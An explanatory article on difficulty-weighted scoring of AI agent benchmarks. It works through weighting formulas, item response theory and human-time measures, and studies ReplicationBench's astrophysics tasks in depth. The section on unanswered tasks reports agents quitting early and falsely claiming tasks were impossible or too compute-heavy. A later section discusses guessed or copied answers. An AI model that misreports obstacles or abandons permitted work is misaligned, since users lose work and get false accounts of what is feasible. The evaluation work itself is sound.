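# Scoring AI agents on research tasks by difficulty: human ratings, model performance and weighted scores

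## What does it mean to score AI agents by task difficulty?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, that researchers use to measure how much work an AI system can do on its own. The tasks in one benchmark can take anywhere from a few seconds to several days, so an average score doesn't show whether the system completed mostly short tasks or long ones. Benchmark designers therefore often rate each task's difficulty, report results by difficulty level, or give harder tasks more weight in the final score.

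### Agents and research tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code interpreter, in a loop to carry out a task in many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a program. Software called a harness or scaffold carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A better harness can therefore raise the benchmark score of an unchanged model.

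A research task is a piece of scientific or machine-learning work with a checkable result. Some benchmarks test one step of a scientific workflow, such as an analysis or a piece of code. In its survey of the field, *FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes others that require the agent to reproduce a whole paper, or that turn a published study into a research problem and withhold the solution. Checking a result requires something to compare it with, which *Into the Unknown* (2026) calls the anchor. The paper observes that, in existing benchmarks, the anchor exists because a person has already done the work. The anchor may be a published result, the best published value on some measure, the scores of experts who attempted the same task, or a medal threshold from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions.

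*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 93 tasks, each built from a different published paper, in fields from antenna design to computational biology. In one task, the agent must reproduce the resonances of a multilayer optical grating in a physics simulator. It receives the paper, a specification of the experiment and the simulator. It must submit a code package that regenerates the evidence from scratch, because the evaluators delete the agent's output files and rerun everything before marking it. Time limits for the tasks range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

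### From a run to a score

Each attempt at a task is called a trial. A model's output varies between trials, so researchers usually run several and average the scores. They score each trial in one of two ways. With pass/fail scoring, the agent gets 1 if its result meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. With partial credit, it gets a score between 0 and 1 based on the requirements it meets.

*PaperBenchX* reports both a partial score and a full reproduction rate. Experts divided each task into small requirements, a median of 38 per task, and gave each requirement a weight. The partial score is the weighted share of requirements the agent satisfied, and a task counts as fully reproduced only if that score is above 90%. The strongest of ten agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the Codex harness, had a mean partial score of 59%. In the same runs, it fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers,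 or 14%.

Whether a benchmark gives partial credit or counts only completed tasks can change how agents rank. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long office and desktop-computer tasks, reports 49.5% partial credit for GPT-5.5 and 48.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 when both could issue several actions at once. When only completed tasks count, Opus 4.7 leads with 18.2% to GPT-5.5's 13.0%. The reversal is fragile because the 0.6-point gap in partial credit is close to a tie. But Opus 4.7's five-point lead on completed tasks disappears under partial credit, even though neither measure weights tasks by difficulty.

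Whatever the convention, the results can be put in a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and the agent's result on that task in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab, a university group that publishes a textbook on measuring AI systems, calls this table the response matrix. An ordinary leaderboard averages the results in each row. Scoring by difficulty also requires a source of information about how hard the task in each column is.

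### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, measured by expert ratings or by the time people need to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals. On their scale, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading-strategy tester to run about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

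Model difficulty is how hard a task is for AI systems, inferred from how often they fail it. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, ranks its 58 tasks by their success rates over 72 attempts each, three by each of 24 models. The rates range from 12.5% for the hardest task to near 85% for the easiest tasks.

A task's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for AI agents. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), which draws on experience reviewing tasks for a benchmark of command-line work, accepts difficulty for a human expert as a reasonable starting point. But it warns that things people find straightforward, such as navigating an interactive text-based program, can stall an agent completely.

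If a benchmark defines difficulty by how often models fail a task, it can't test whether agents fail hard tasks more often, because that is true by definition. Suppose that all 58 tasks in a benchmark were equally difficult, and that each of 72 attempts at each task had a 50% chance of success. The tasks' success rates would still vary by chance. If the tasks were sorted by those rates, the "hardest" would typically be near 36% and the "easiest" near 64%, and a chart of success against difficulty would slope downwards even though no task was harder than another. The success rates in *RideWay* vary much more than that, so its tasks do differ in difficulty.

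Researchers can validly use one group of agents' success rates to help predict how a different agent will do. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks to try to predict a task's difficulty for models from features available before any run, such as the task's description. Such work can show whether AI systems fail on the same tasks and whether those failures are predictable. To learn whether agents struggle on the same tasks as people, researchers need a difficulty rating that doesn't depend on the agents' results.

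Designers can also use model failure earlier, when they choose the tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that the designers of two well-known question sets, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, removed problems that the best models of the time could answer. This removes model successes at every level of human difficulty, so it can weaken a relation between human difficulty and model success that existed in the unfiltered pool.

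### Three ways to report a result

The simplest score is the unweighted score, an average in which every task counts equally. It is easy to interpret as the share of tasks the agent completed, but it depends on the mix of tasks. If the designer adds fifty easy tasks, every agent's score rises.

A second way to report results is to give a separate score for each difficulty bin, a group of tasks with the same or similar rating. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers customer-management software rather than research, is a recent example. Its designers labelled 199 tasks easy, 208 medium and 148 hard. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score of 16 agents in every bin: 88% on easy tasks, 82% on medium and 80% on hard. The agents scored between 72% and 88% on easy tasks and between 50% and 80% on hard tasks, so the hard tasks account for more of the gap between the best and worst agents.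 A single average would hide this difference. However, three scores do not give a single ranking when one agent leads on easy tasks and another on hard ones.

A difficulty-weighted score goes back to one number but lets the harder tasks count for more. If s_i is the agent's score on task i, and w_i is the weight that the designer gives to that task, the weighted score is

S_w = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

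The formula multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products, and divides the total by the sum of the weights. The division keeps the result between 0 and 1. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the result is the ordinary average.

Take an agent that scores 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.4 on medium and 0.1 on hard, with the same number of tasks in each bin. Its unweighted score is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.467. Now give the bins weights of 1, 2 and 3:

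| Bin | Score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | 6 | 2.0 |

The weighted score is 2.0 / 6 = 0.333. The agent's performance is the same, but half of the total weight is now on the hard bin, where the agent does worst, and only a sixth is on the easy bin.

The example assumes the same number of tasks at each difficulty level, which matters because the number of tasks also acts as a weight. If the benchmark had 60 easy tasks, 30 medium and 10 hard, the same agent would have an unweighted score of 0.67. Weighting each easy, medium and hard task by 1, 2 and 3 would lower the score to 0.54, still well above the unweighted score with equal numbers of tasks. Readers need to know both the weights and the number of tasks at each level to tell how much the hard tasks count.

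A benchmark can use weighted averages to score each task, to combine scores across tasks, or both. *PaperBenchX* weights the requirements within each task but counts its 93 tasks equally. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents and their evaluation, describes weights within a task as reflecting how much each requirement matters, and weights on whole tasks as reflecting how much each task is worth. One benchmark in the survey weights its tasks by recorded human labour time or by estimated price. The meaning of weighting by difficulty rating is less settled, because a hard task isn't necessarily valuable. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports both unweighted and difficulty-weighted scores for the same agents, so readers can see how the weighting changes the results.

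Weights can also reflect how often models fail. In *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-infrastructure work, each check within a task has a weight of 1.1 minus the share of recorded attempts that passed it. Weights therefore range from 0.1 for a check that every attempt passed to 1.1 for one that none passed. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest can score about 0.53, compared with 0.875 unweighted. An agent's score therefore depends partly on which other agents' attempts were used to calculate the weights.

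### The success curve

Bins divide a continuous scale, so a task just inside the hard bin may differ little from one just outside it. A success curve avoids this problem by giving the probability that a particular agent completes a task as a smooth function of the task's difficulty. The usual choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 when x is very negative, through one half at x = 0, to near 1 when x is large.

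Kwa and colleagues fitted one such curve to each agent, with human time as the measure of difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β sets how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half, so h is the human time for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, called the agent's 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount whether the task goes from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

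Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses the same S-shape but takes the difficulties from the test results themselves. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits the simplest version to Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. In its modern use the language models are the test-takers and the benchmark tasks are the questions:

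P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. An agent of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1, and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the table of successes and failures.

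*CWE-bench* (2026) applied the model to eleven agents, each of which had attempted 250 software-security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted curves gave the strongest group of agents a 77% chance of success, a middle group 61% and the weakest group 42%. Under the formula, these chances place the strongest group 1.2 units above the median task and the weakest 0.3 units below it. On a task two units harder than the median, the predicted chances would be about 31% for the strongest group and 9% for the weakest.

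These predictions make the strong assumption that each agent has a single ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that a stronger agent must then have the better chance on every task, whatever its subject. An agent that is good at mathematics but poor at coding doesn't fit this assumption. *PaperBenchX* shows signs of such unevenness, with GPT-6 Astra leading in six research areas and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable leading in three each. Some of this variation is probably luck, though, because the areas average fewer than eight tasks each.

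The two curves look alike but show different things. The difficulties in the Rasch model are model difficulties, estimated from the agents' own results, so a good fit is no evidence that agents and people find the same tasks hard. The curve based on human time can fit poorly if they don't, because its times come from people and its successes from agents. Do human ratings also predict which tasks agents complete? And should tasks that people rate as harder count for more in an agent's score?

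## What did one research benchmark find when it rated and weighted its tasks?

ReplicationBench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published astrophysics papers. Ye and colleagues at Stanford University and the University of Toronto released it in October 2025. They chose astrophysics because researchers do most of their work on computers and often publish the full datasets behind their papers, so an agent can attempt a whole study without a telescope or a laboratory.

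The benchmark went through several versions in 2025. An early workshop version, described in *ResearchBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), had 121 tasks from 22 papers. The October version had 107 tasks from 19 papers, and a later revision has 111 tasks from 20 papers. An optional extension, ReplicationBench-Plus, adds 58 tasks from 11 other papers.

### From a paper to a set of tasks

All the papers had passed peer review, and their main computations had to finish within six hours on a four-core workstation with one graphics processor. Working with the papers' authors, the team split each paper into tasks that together cover its main results. In the 20-paper version, each paper has 2 to 10 tasks. The answer to roughly six in ten tasks is a summary statistic or a fitted model parameter.

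Each run covers one paper. The agent receives the paper's text, the data, a description of the software environment and the list of tasks. The team removed the figures and masked numbers in the text that would reveal an answer. The agent can run Python and shell commands and edit files, but it may not use the original authors' code. It has up to six hours and five million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the end, the agent submits its answers to all the paper's tasks together.

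A program then compares each number with the published one. The paper's authors set a tolerance for each value, because two correct analyses can differ slightly if they draw different random samples. If a task asks for several values, all of them must fall within tolerance, so an agent that gets eight out of nine right gets no credit for that task. An agent can get partial credit only for the paper as a whole, by completing some of its tasks. This is one reason the team wanted tasks of very different difficulty, since an agent that can't replicate a whole paper may still complete its easier parts.

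One of the easiest tasks, rated 1, comes from a study of waves in the motions of stars near the Sun. The agent opens a table from Gaia, a European satellite that maps stars, and counts the stars that meet four conditions. Three concern measurement quality, and the fourth requires the star to lie within 250 parsecs of the Sun in the plane of the Galaxy. The answer is 864,268 stars.

A task rated 4, from the Plus extension, concerns pairs of merging black holes. The agent uses the output of an earlier statistical analysis to work out how the merger rate varies with the mass of the heavier black hole. It must find the three masses at which the rate peaks, which are close to 10, 19 and 33 times the mass of the Sun. For each peak, it must report a median and both ends of a 90% interval, so it needs nine correct numbers.

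A task rated 9 asks the agent to write and debug a whole force solver, rebuilding the core of Abacus, a program that simulates how gravity moves large numbers of particles. The agent divides a cube of space into 11 × 11 × 11 cells. For each particle, it directly adds up the pull of all the particles in the same cell and the 124 nearest cells, and it approximates the pull of everything farther away. It then calculates the same forces with Ewald summation, a high-precision method, and reports a single number, the median relative difference between the two results, which is about 0.000011.

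### The difficulty scale

The rating estimates how long a task would take an expert in the field who is not one of the paper's authors. The scale is logarithmic and runs from 1, a few minutes, to 9, several weeks. A level 10, for a month or more, also exists, but no task has that rating. Most tasks sit in the lower half of the scale:

| Difficulty rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
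| Tasks, October version (107) | 11 | 11 | 24 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Tasks, revised version (111) | 11 | 11 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

On a logarithmic scale, if level 1 means five minutes and level 9 means three 40-hour weeks, each step up multiplies the time by about 2.5, and level 5 means about three hours. But when Ye and colleagues had a language model draft the tasks for the Plus extension, their instructions described level 5 as tens of hours. The order of the levels is clear, but a middle level such as 5 could mean an afternoon's work or most of a week's, depending on which description the rater had in mind.

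### Results by difficulty level

Models did better on tasks with lower ratings in both the workshop and October versions. The workshop version grouped the results as easy (levels 1 to 3), medium (4 and 5), hard (6 and 7) and expert (8 and 9). This pattern would be expected if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents. It isn't true by definition, because the ratings came from people.

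The workshop chart by Ye and colleagues includes 174 results in the easy bin but only 31 in the expert bin, or about eight for each of the four models. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts would fail all of them 43% of the time. With so few results, it's hard to tell a model that occasionally completes expert tasks from one that never does.

The hardest tasks also aren't independent. The four Abacus tasks have an average rating of 8.8. If their ratings are whole numbers, three are 9s and one is an 8, so this one paper supplies three of the four level 9 tasks in the later versions. All four are also closely related. Their names all refer to the accuracy or error of calculated forces in the 90-task adaptation of the benchmark that Ye and colleagues released, which is hosted by Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations. An agent that can't build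 the force solver will probably fail all four, so success at level 9 depends heavily on whether an agent can write one particular kind of simulation code. The lower part of the scale is more reliable, since levels 1 to 5 hold 87 of the 111 tasks in the revised version.

### Weighted and unweighted scores

In the October version, Ye and colleagues tested five models and averaged their scores over three runs per paper. The table also gives the share of tasks each model answered and the accuracy of those answers.

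| Model | Unweighted score | Standard deviation | Difficulty-weighted score | Relative fall | Tasks answered | Accuracy on answered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.193 | 0.015 | 0.174 | 10% | 93% | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.183 | 0.042 | 0.166 | 9% | 94% | 21% |
| o3 | 0.136 | 0.011 | 0.111 | 18% | 69% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.106 | 0.013 | 0.078 | 26% | 51% | 21% |
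| o4-mini | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 8% | 58% | 16% |

Every score falls when harder tasks count for more. The five models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads o4-mini by 0.026 on the unweighted score but by only 0.004 on the weighted one. In the Plus extension, the order also stays the same, but weighting widens the gap between the two leaders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 score 0.271 and 0.268 unweighted, compared with 0.254 and 0.232 weighted.

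Some of the order is uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads Claude 4 Sonnet by 0.010, a quarter of the latter's standard deviation, so the results don't show which is better. The 0.030 gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more reliable because it is more than twice the standard deviation of either. But standard deviations estimated from three runs are rough, and they don't account for chance in the choice of papers, which could matter a great deal with only 19.

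The revised version added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a total of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.22 unweighted and 0.19 weighted, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and 0.15, and o4-mini scored 0.14 and 0.12. Weighting again lowered the scores and left the order almost unchanged. The standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.03, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.04 lead over GPT-5 is at most weak evidence that it performs better.

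Changes to the benchmark changed the models' results far more than weighting did. In the workshop version, o3 came first with 0.203 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was third of four with 0.134. In the October version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first and o3 had fallen to 0.136. One likely cause is the token limit, which rose from three million to five million. In the workshop version, a paper with no valid submission scored zero, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the token or time limit in 32% of its runs, while o3 never did. The set of papers also changed, and the workshop scores come from a single attempt per paper, so the token limit may not explain the whole reversal.

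These scores all come from 2025 models. Other benchmarks have since tested newer agents on similar work. *PRBench* (2026), for instance, has agents reproduce physics papers from start to finish, and the models tested include GPT-5.3-Codex. It counts a run as successful only if the agent scores above 0.9 on every grading dimension. In *PaperBenchX*, the best of the ten agents fully reproduced 14% of the papers, and 71 of the 93 papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. That 14% isn't comparable with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.22 on ReplicationBench, because the 14% is a share of whole papers and the 0.22 is an average over the tasks within papers. Scores on Harbor's 90-task adaptation wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2025 scores either, since it leaves out some of the tasks.

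### What the weights do within a paper

The main ReplicationBench score is an average over papers, and the weighting takes place before that average. According to Ye and colleagues, the score for each paper weights its tasks either equally or by difficulty, and the benchmark score is then the mean across papers. For P papers, the weighted version is

S = (1/P) Σ_p ( Σ_i w_i s_i / Σ_i w_i )

The part in brackets is the same weighted average as before, taken over the tasks i in paper p. The workshop description is the fullest account of the method, but neither it nor the October paper gives the formula for converting a rating into a weight.

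The missing formula matters, because the ratings are logarithmic. The weight could be the rating itself, in which case a task rated 6 counts three times as much as one rated 2. Or it could be the estimated time, which would be about 39 times as long if each level multiplies the time by 2.5. Take a paper with three tasks rated 2, 4 and 6, on which an agent has average scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The unweighted score is 0.167. Weighting by the ratings gives

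(2 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.05) / 12 = 0.125

which is 25% lower. Weighting by time gives 0.069, a fall of 59%, because the hardest task then has 84% of the weight. The falls of 8% to 26% in the October results look more like the first case. That is only a hint, since the size of the fall also depends on how much the ratings vary within each paper.

The benchmark averages scores over papers, so each paper in the 20-paper version makes up 5% of the score, however many tasks it has and however hard they are. A study of clouds on Mars has two tasks with an average rating of 3.0, and each counts for 2.5% of the score on average. Abacus has four tasks with an average rating of 8.8, and each counts for 1.25% on average. A typical Mars task therefore has twice the weight of a typical Abacus task in both the difficulty-weighted and unweighted scores. A study of the properties of galaxies has ten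 tasks, which count for only 0.5% each on average. If the team had instead pooled all 111 tasks and weighted them by rating, Abacus would have made up about 8% of the score and the Mars study just over 1%.

The difficulty-weighted score therefore gives an agent extra credit for completing the harder tasks within each paper, but not for completing tasks from a harder paper. Because the tasks being compared share a subject, a dataset and a set of authors, an agent's weakness on the topics of the hard papers can't explain a weighted score that is lower than its unweighted one. The lower score means that the agent's successes were concentrated, on balance, among the easier tasks of the same papers.

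### Unanswered tasks and early errors

On ReplicationBench, agents often missed hard tasks because they tried and failed, but also often because they never tried. Agents could submit before the 360-minute limit, and many did so very early, wrongly reporting that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. The average run lasted about 10 minutes for o3, 16 minutes for o4-mini and almost two hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), a set of informal notes by the project's lead author, describes o3 and o4-mini as terse and quick to give up, and GPT-5 as more persistent.

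The number of tasks a model answered affected its ranking more than the weights did. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fourth of five on the unweighted score, but it answered only half of the tasks. Its accuracy on those tasks was 21%, the second highest. This doesn't prove that it was the second most capable model, because Ye and colleagues found that models were more likely to attempt easier tasks, and skipping hard tasks raises a model's accuracy on the ones it answers.

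Leaving hard tasks blank also makes success rates fall more steeply as difficulty ratings rise, because agents score zero on those tasks even if they could have completed some of them. The October table partly fits this explanation. The two Claude models answered over 90% of the tasks, and weighting lowered their scores by about 10%. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer, and their scores fell by 18% and 26%. The exception is o4-mini, which answered 58% of the tasks but lost only 8% of its score. Its scores are so low that a few lucky or unlucky answers could account for this. Five models are too few to settle the question. A chart of success rates at each difficulty level, counting only answered tasks, would be more informative.

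Errors also spread from one task to the next. Many papers consist of a chain of steps, such as cleaning the data, fitting a model and calculating a physical quantity from the fit. *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* points out that an early mistake can spoil nearly all the later calculations, and that the easier tasks usually come first. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of three steps when the earlier ones are right, and always fails after a mistake, its success rates are 60%, 36% and 22%, even though the steps are equally hard for it. When human difficulty ratings rise along the chain, as they usually do, a fall in success caused partly by the order of the tasks will look like an effect of difficulty. The notes also say that the best of several runs scores much higher than the average run, as one would expect if a single early mistake can ruin a run.

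Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at a study of gas flowing out of galaxies shows how this happens. The study involves separating each line in a galaxy's spectrum into a narrow part and a broad part, then measuring the gas behind the broad part. In the first task, the agent separated the lines fairly well. In the second, it ignored an instruction to reuse that result and wrote new code that fitted only a narrow part. By the fifth task, it was mixing quantities from the two analyses, and its final estimates of the outflow were wrong. The tasks in this paper have an average rating of only 2.2, but the agent struggled to keep five short tasks consistent with one another, a difficulty that rating each task on its own may not capture.

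Other failures had little to do with the science. On a study of dust and gas in nearby galaxies, also with an average rating of 2.2, Claude 4 Sonnet made more than ten failed tool calls in a row, apparently because it kept leaving out the code to be run. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on a paper with large simulation files because it couldn't write a script that handled them within the time and memory limits. An astrophysicist rating those tasks would have had no reason to expect the first problem, and might have expected the second only if they knew how large the files were.

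Some agents understood a task but used the wrong method. In one task, from a paper on calibrating a radio instrument that had an average rating of 6.0, o3 had to calculate how well the data supported models of increasing complexity. It used a standard approximation instead of the equation printed in the paper. The resulting curve had roughly the right shape, but its peak was in the wrong place and the values didn't match. The researcher who reviewed the attempt thought it notable that the agent had grasped the general idea of the task at all, but the automatic grader gives no credit for that.

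Ten researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed runs in this way, and their judgments suggest that the agents had more trouble carrying out the work than understanding it. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave three models an average of 3.56 for interpreting the task and 3.09 for execution quality. Of the failed tasks they reviewed, about 15% involved a serious misunderstanding of the assignment and 12% were purely technical failures. In the rest, the agent made some progress before a bug, a wrong calculation or a logical error stopped it.

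### Guessed and copied answers

Because only the final numbers count, a correct guess earns the same credit as a correct analysis. To estimate how often a guess would be right, Ye and colleagues took away the models' ability to run code and made them guess every answer. The models were right 4% to 8% of the time, either because they remembered the published values or because they were lucky. For o4-mini the rate was 7% to 8%, about the same as its score of 0.080 with all its tools. The lowest scores are therefore no higher than a model could get without doing the analysis. This doesn't show that o4-mini guessed in the real runs, where the instructions forbade guessing and the team found no sign of it.

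The team also ran the agents on papers with the answers left in the text. In the workshop version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.134 to 0.463, and weighting by difficulty lowered it by less than 1%, compared with 18% when the answers were masked. Copying could explain this, since the answer to a hard task is as easy to copy as the answer to an easy one. In the October version, however, weighting lowered the same model's score by 9% when the answers were visible, about as much as when they were masked. A small gap between weighted and unweighted scores might be a reason to check for leaked answers, but it couldn't establish that an agent had used them.

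### Where the ratings come from

All the weighted scores depend on ratings that Ye and colleagues describe as estimates. For the main set, the researchers who wrote each astrophysics paper rated its tasks, using detailed guidance from the team to keep the scale consistent. The team still expects some variation between papers. Each author had to judge how long the work would take someone who hadn't done it before, and different authors may have had different colleagues in mind. If an author rated everything a level too high, the effect on the weighted score would be limited, because the weighting works within papers. The effect on the results by level would be larger, because those results put tasks from all the papers on one scale.

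In the Plus extension, a language model proposed the tasks and their ratings, which experts then reviewed. The prompt asked for a range of difficulties, with at least one task above level 4 and no more than one below level 2 for each paper. This quota could lead the model to rate a task as hard just to meet it. Neither set's ratings come from timing an expert on the tasks.

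## How do experts rate the difficulty of a task?

Estimating how long a task would take, as the ReplicationBench raters did, is quick because nobody has to do the task. Timing qualified people as they work gives more reliable numbers, but one long task can take days of professional labour. Some benchmarks avoid exact times by sorting tasks into broad bands or scoring several kinds of difficulty. Others use results from human competitions or difficulty estimates from a language model.

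### Estimated time

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) describe how human experts estimated the time needed for each of the 101 tasks in their benchmark, MBABench-2.0. In each task, an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The experts made each estimate right after the task was created, for a modeller with at least three years' experience who has built similar spreadsheets but may still have to look things up. They split the job into steps, from reading the instructions to debugging, and split the main building work into smaller steps. They gave each step a range of times and added up the midpoints.

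One task is to model a company's finances for every day of a ten-year period, value the company and answer 130 questions. The experts estimated that this would take about nine hours. Their longest estimate for any task is 33 hours.

Experts who estimate a task part by part are less likely to overlook the checking and debugging. But their total covers only the steps they thought of, and an expert who has just seen a task created may forget how long a newcomer would take to find the right approach.

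### Bands, tiers and composite scores

An expert may be sure that a task takes less than an hour without knowing whether it takes 25 minutes or 40. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024, therefore uses four time bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Raters chose a band for each problem by imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

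MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), in which agents enter 75 past Kaggle competitions, sorts the competitions into three levels of complexity. A competition has low complexity if an experienced machine-learning engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting model training. The complexity is medium if the work would take two to ten hours, and high if it would take longer.

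The research institute Epoch AI sorts the mathematics problems in its FrontierMath benchmark into tiers by level. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. When Glazer, Erdil and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, they rated the background a problem requires separately from the time it takes to solve. They split that time into the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas and the hours needed to carry them out.

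Bands are easier to assign than exact times, but they discard information. In SWE-bench Verified, a 16-minute fix and a 59-minute fix get the same label. Most of the tasks also fall in the easier bands, with only 45 of the 500 in the two bands above an hour.

MBABench-2.0 has a composite rating as well as its time estimates. Each task gets a score from 1 to 6 for scope, general modelling, finance knowledge and Excel skills. Scope and modelling have a weight of one third each, and the other two have one sixth each. The weighted sum, rounded to the nearest whole number with halves going up, is the difficulty level. Take a task that scores 4 for scope, 3 for modelling, 4 for finance and 3 for Excel:

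4/3 + 3/3 + 4/6 + 3/6 = 3.5

This rounds up to level 4, medium-hard. With a 2 for Excel instead of a 3, the sum would be 3.33, which rounds down to level 3, medium. A one-point difference in a low-weight category can therefore move a task a whole level.

A weighted sum also lets an easy aspect offset a hard one. Suppose a small task scores 2 for scope, 2 for modelling and 3 for Excel, but 6 for finance knowledge, which means it needs deep expertise in a very specialised field. Its weighted sum is 2.83, so it counts as medium, although most people would probably fail it. The four separate scores would show that the task is hard because of the finance knowledge it needs.

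### Results from human competitions

Competitions supply human results that benchmark designers don't have to pay for. Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 computer-security challenges from four capture-the-flag contests, in which teams race to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. It measures difficulty by first-solve time, the time the fastest team took to solve a challenge. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

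First-solve times are measured on skilled people who were trying to win. But a first-solve time depends on how many teams enter. Suppose the typical team needs four hours for a challenge, and about two thirds of teams need between 1.5 and 11 hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 10 teams will typically take about 54 minutes and the fastest of 100 about 20 minutes. The first-solve time also depends on the order in which teams attempt the challenges. If the strong teams all leave an easy challenge until late in the contest, its first-solve time will be long.

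*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng et al., 2024) used far more of the contestants' results. For school mathematics contests, it started from the percentage of students who solved each problem. For programming contests and chess puzzles, it used Glicko-2, a rating system designed for chess players, which treats each attempt as a match between a person and a problem. A problem gets a high rating if strong contestants fail to solve it. The resulting scale is fine-grained and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the problems. However, it requires many people to attempt each problem, and few people will ever attempt a specific research task such as rebuilding a particular astrophysics simulator.

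### Ratings by a language model

A language model can rate thousands of tasks without the cost of expert labour. In OlympicArena, a collection of reasoning problems that Ding and colleagues review, language models sorted the problems into three levels by the abilities each one requires. A model also drafted the ratings for the ReplicationBench-Plus extension.

Poeltl and colleagues tried AI time estimates for MBABench-2.0, but found them too unreliable and had people make the estimates instead. *AgentTime* (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol to predict how long tasks would take a person and how long they would take the model itself. Changing "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" in the question shifted the predictions by only about 3%, but this stability doesn't show that they are accurate. Fable's estimates were about four times as long for people as for itself,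 and Sol's were about three times as long. In an extreme case, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours, or about two working years, for a person.

Models can also rate how difficult a task is for them. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their own effort, ability and confidence, among other things, from 1 to 10. Effort or ability ratings usually predicted wrong answers better than confidence ratings did. But these ratings describe difficulty for the model, and the models gave them after attempting the task, so they can't substitute for the time a task takes a human.

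*BRIDGE* (2026) fits a difficulty scale to models' successes and failures, calibrates the scale against known human times, and then predicts human times for tasks that nobody has timed. This could save a lot of money but, like any rating based on models' results, the predictions can't be used to test whether human difficulty predicts model success.

### How METR measures human time

Kwa and colleagues did their timing work at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's current suite has 228 tasks. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that Rein, Becker and colleagues described in 2025.

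METR times skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the HCAST tasks, they work in the same software environment as the agents and generally have the same instructions and tools. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. It uses the task's scoring program to determine whether an attempt has succeeded, as it would for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four attempts.

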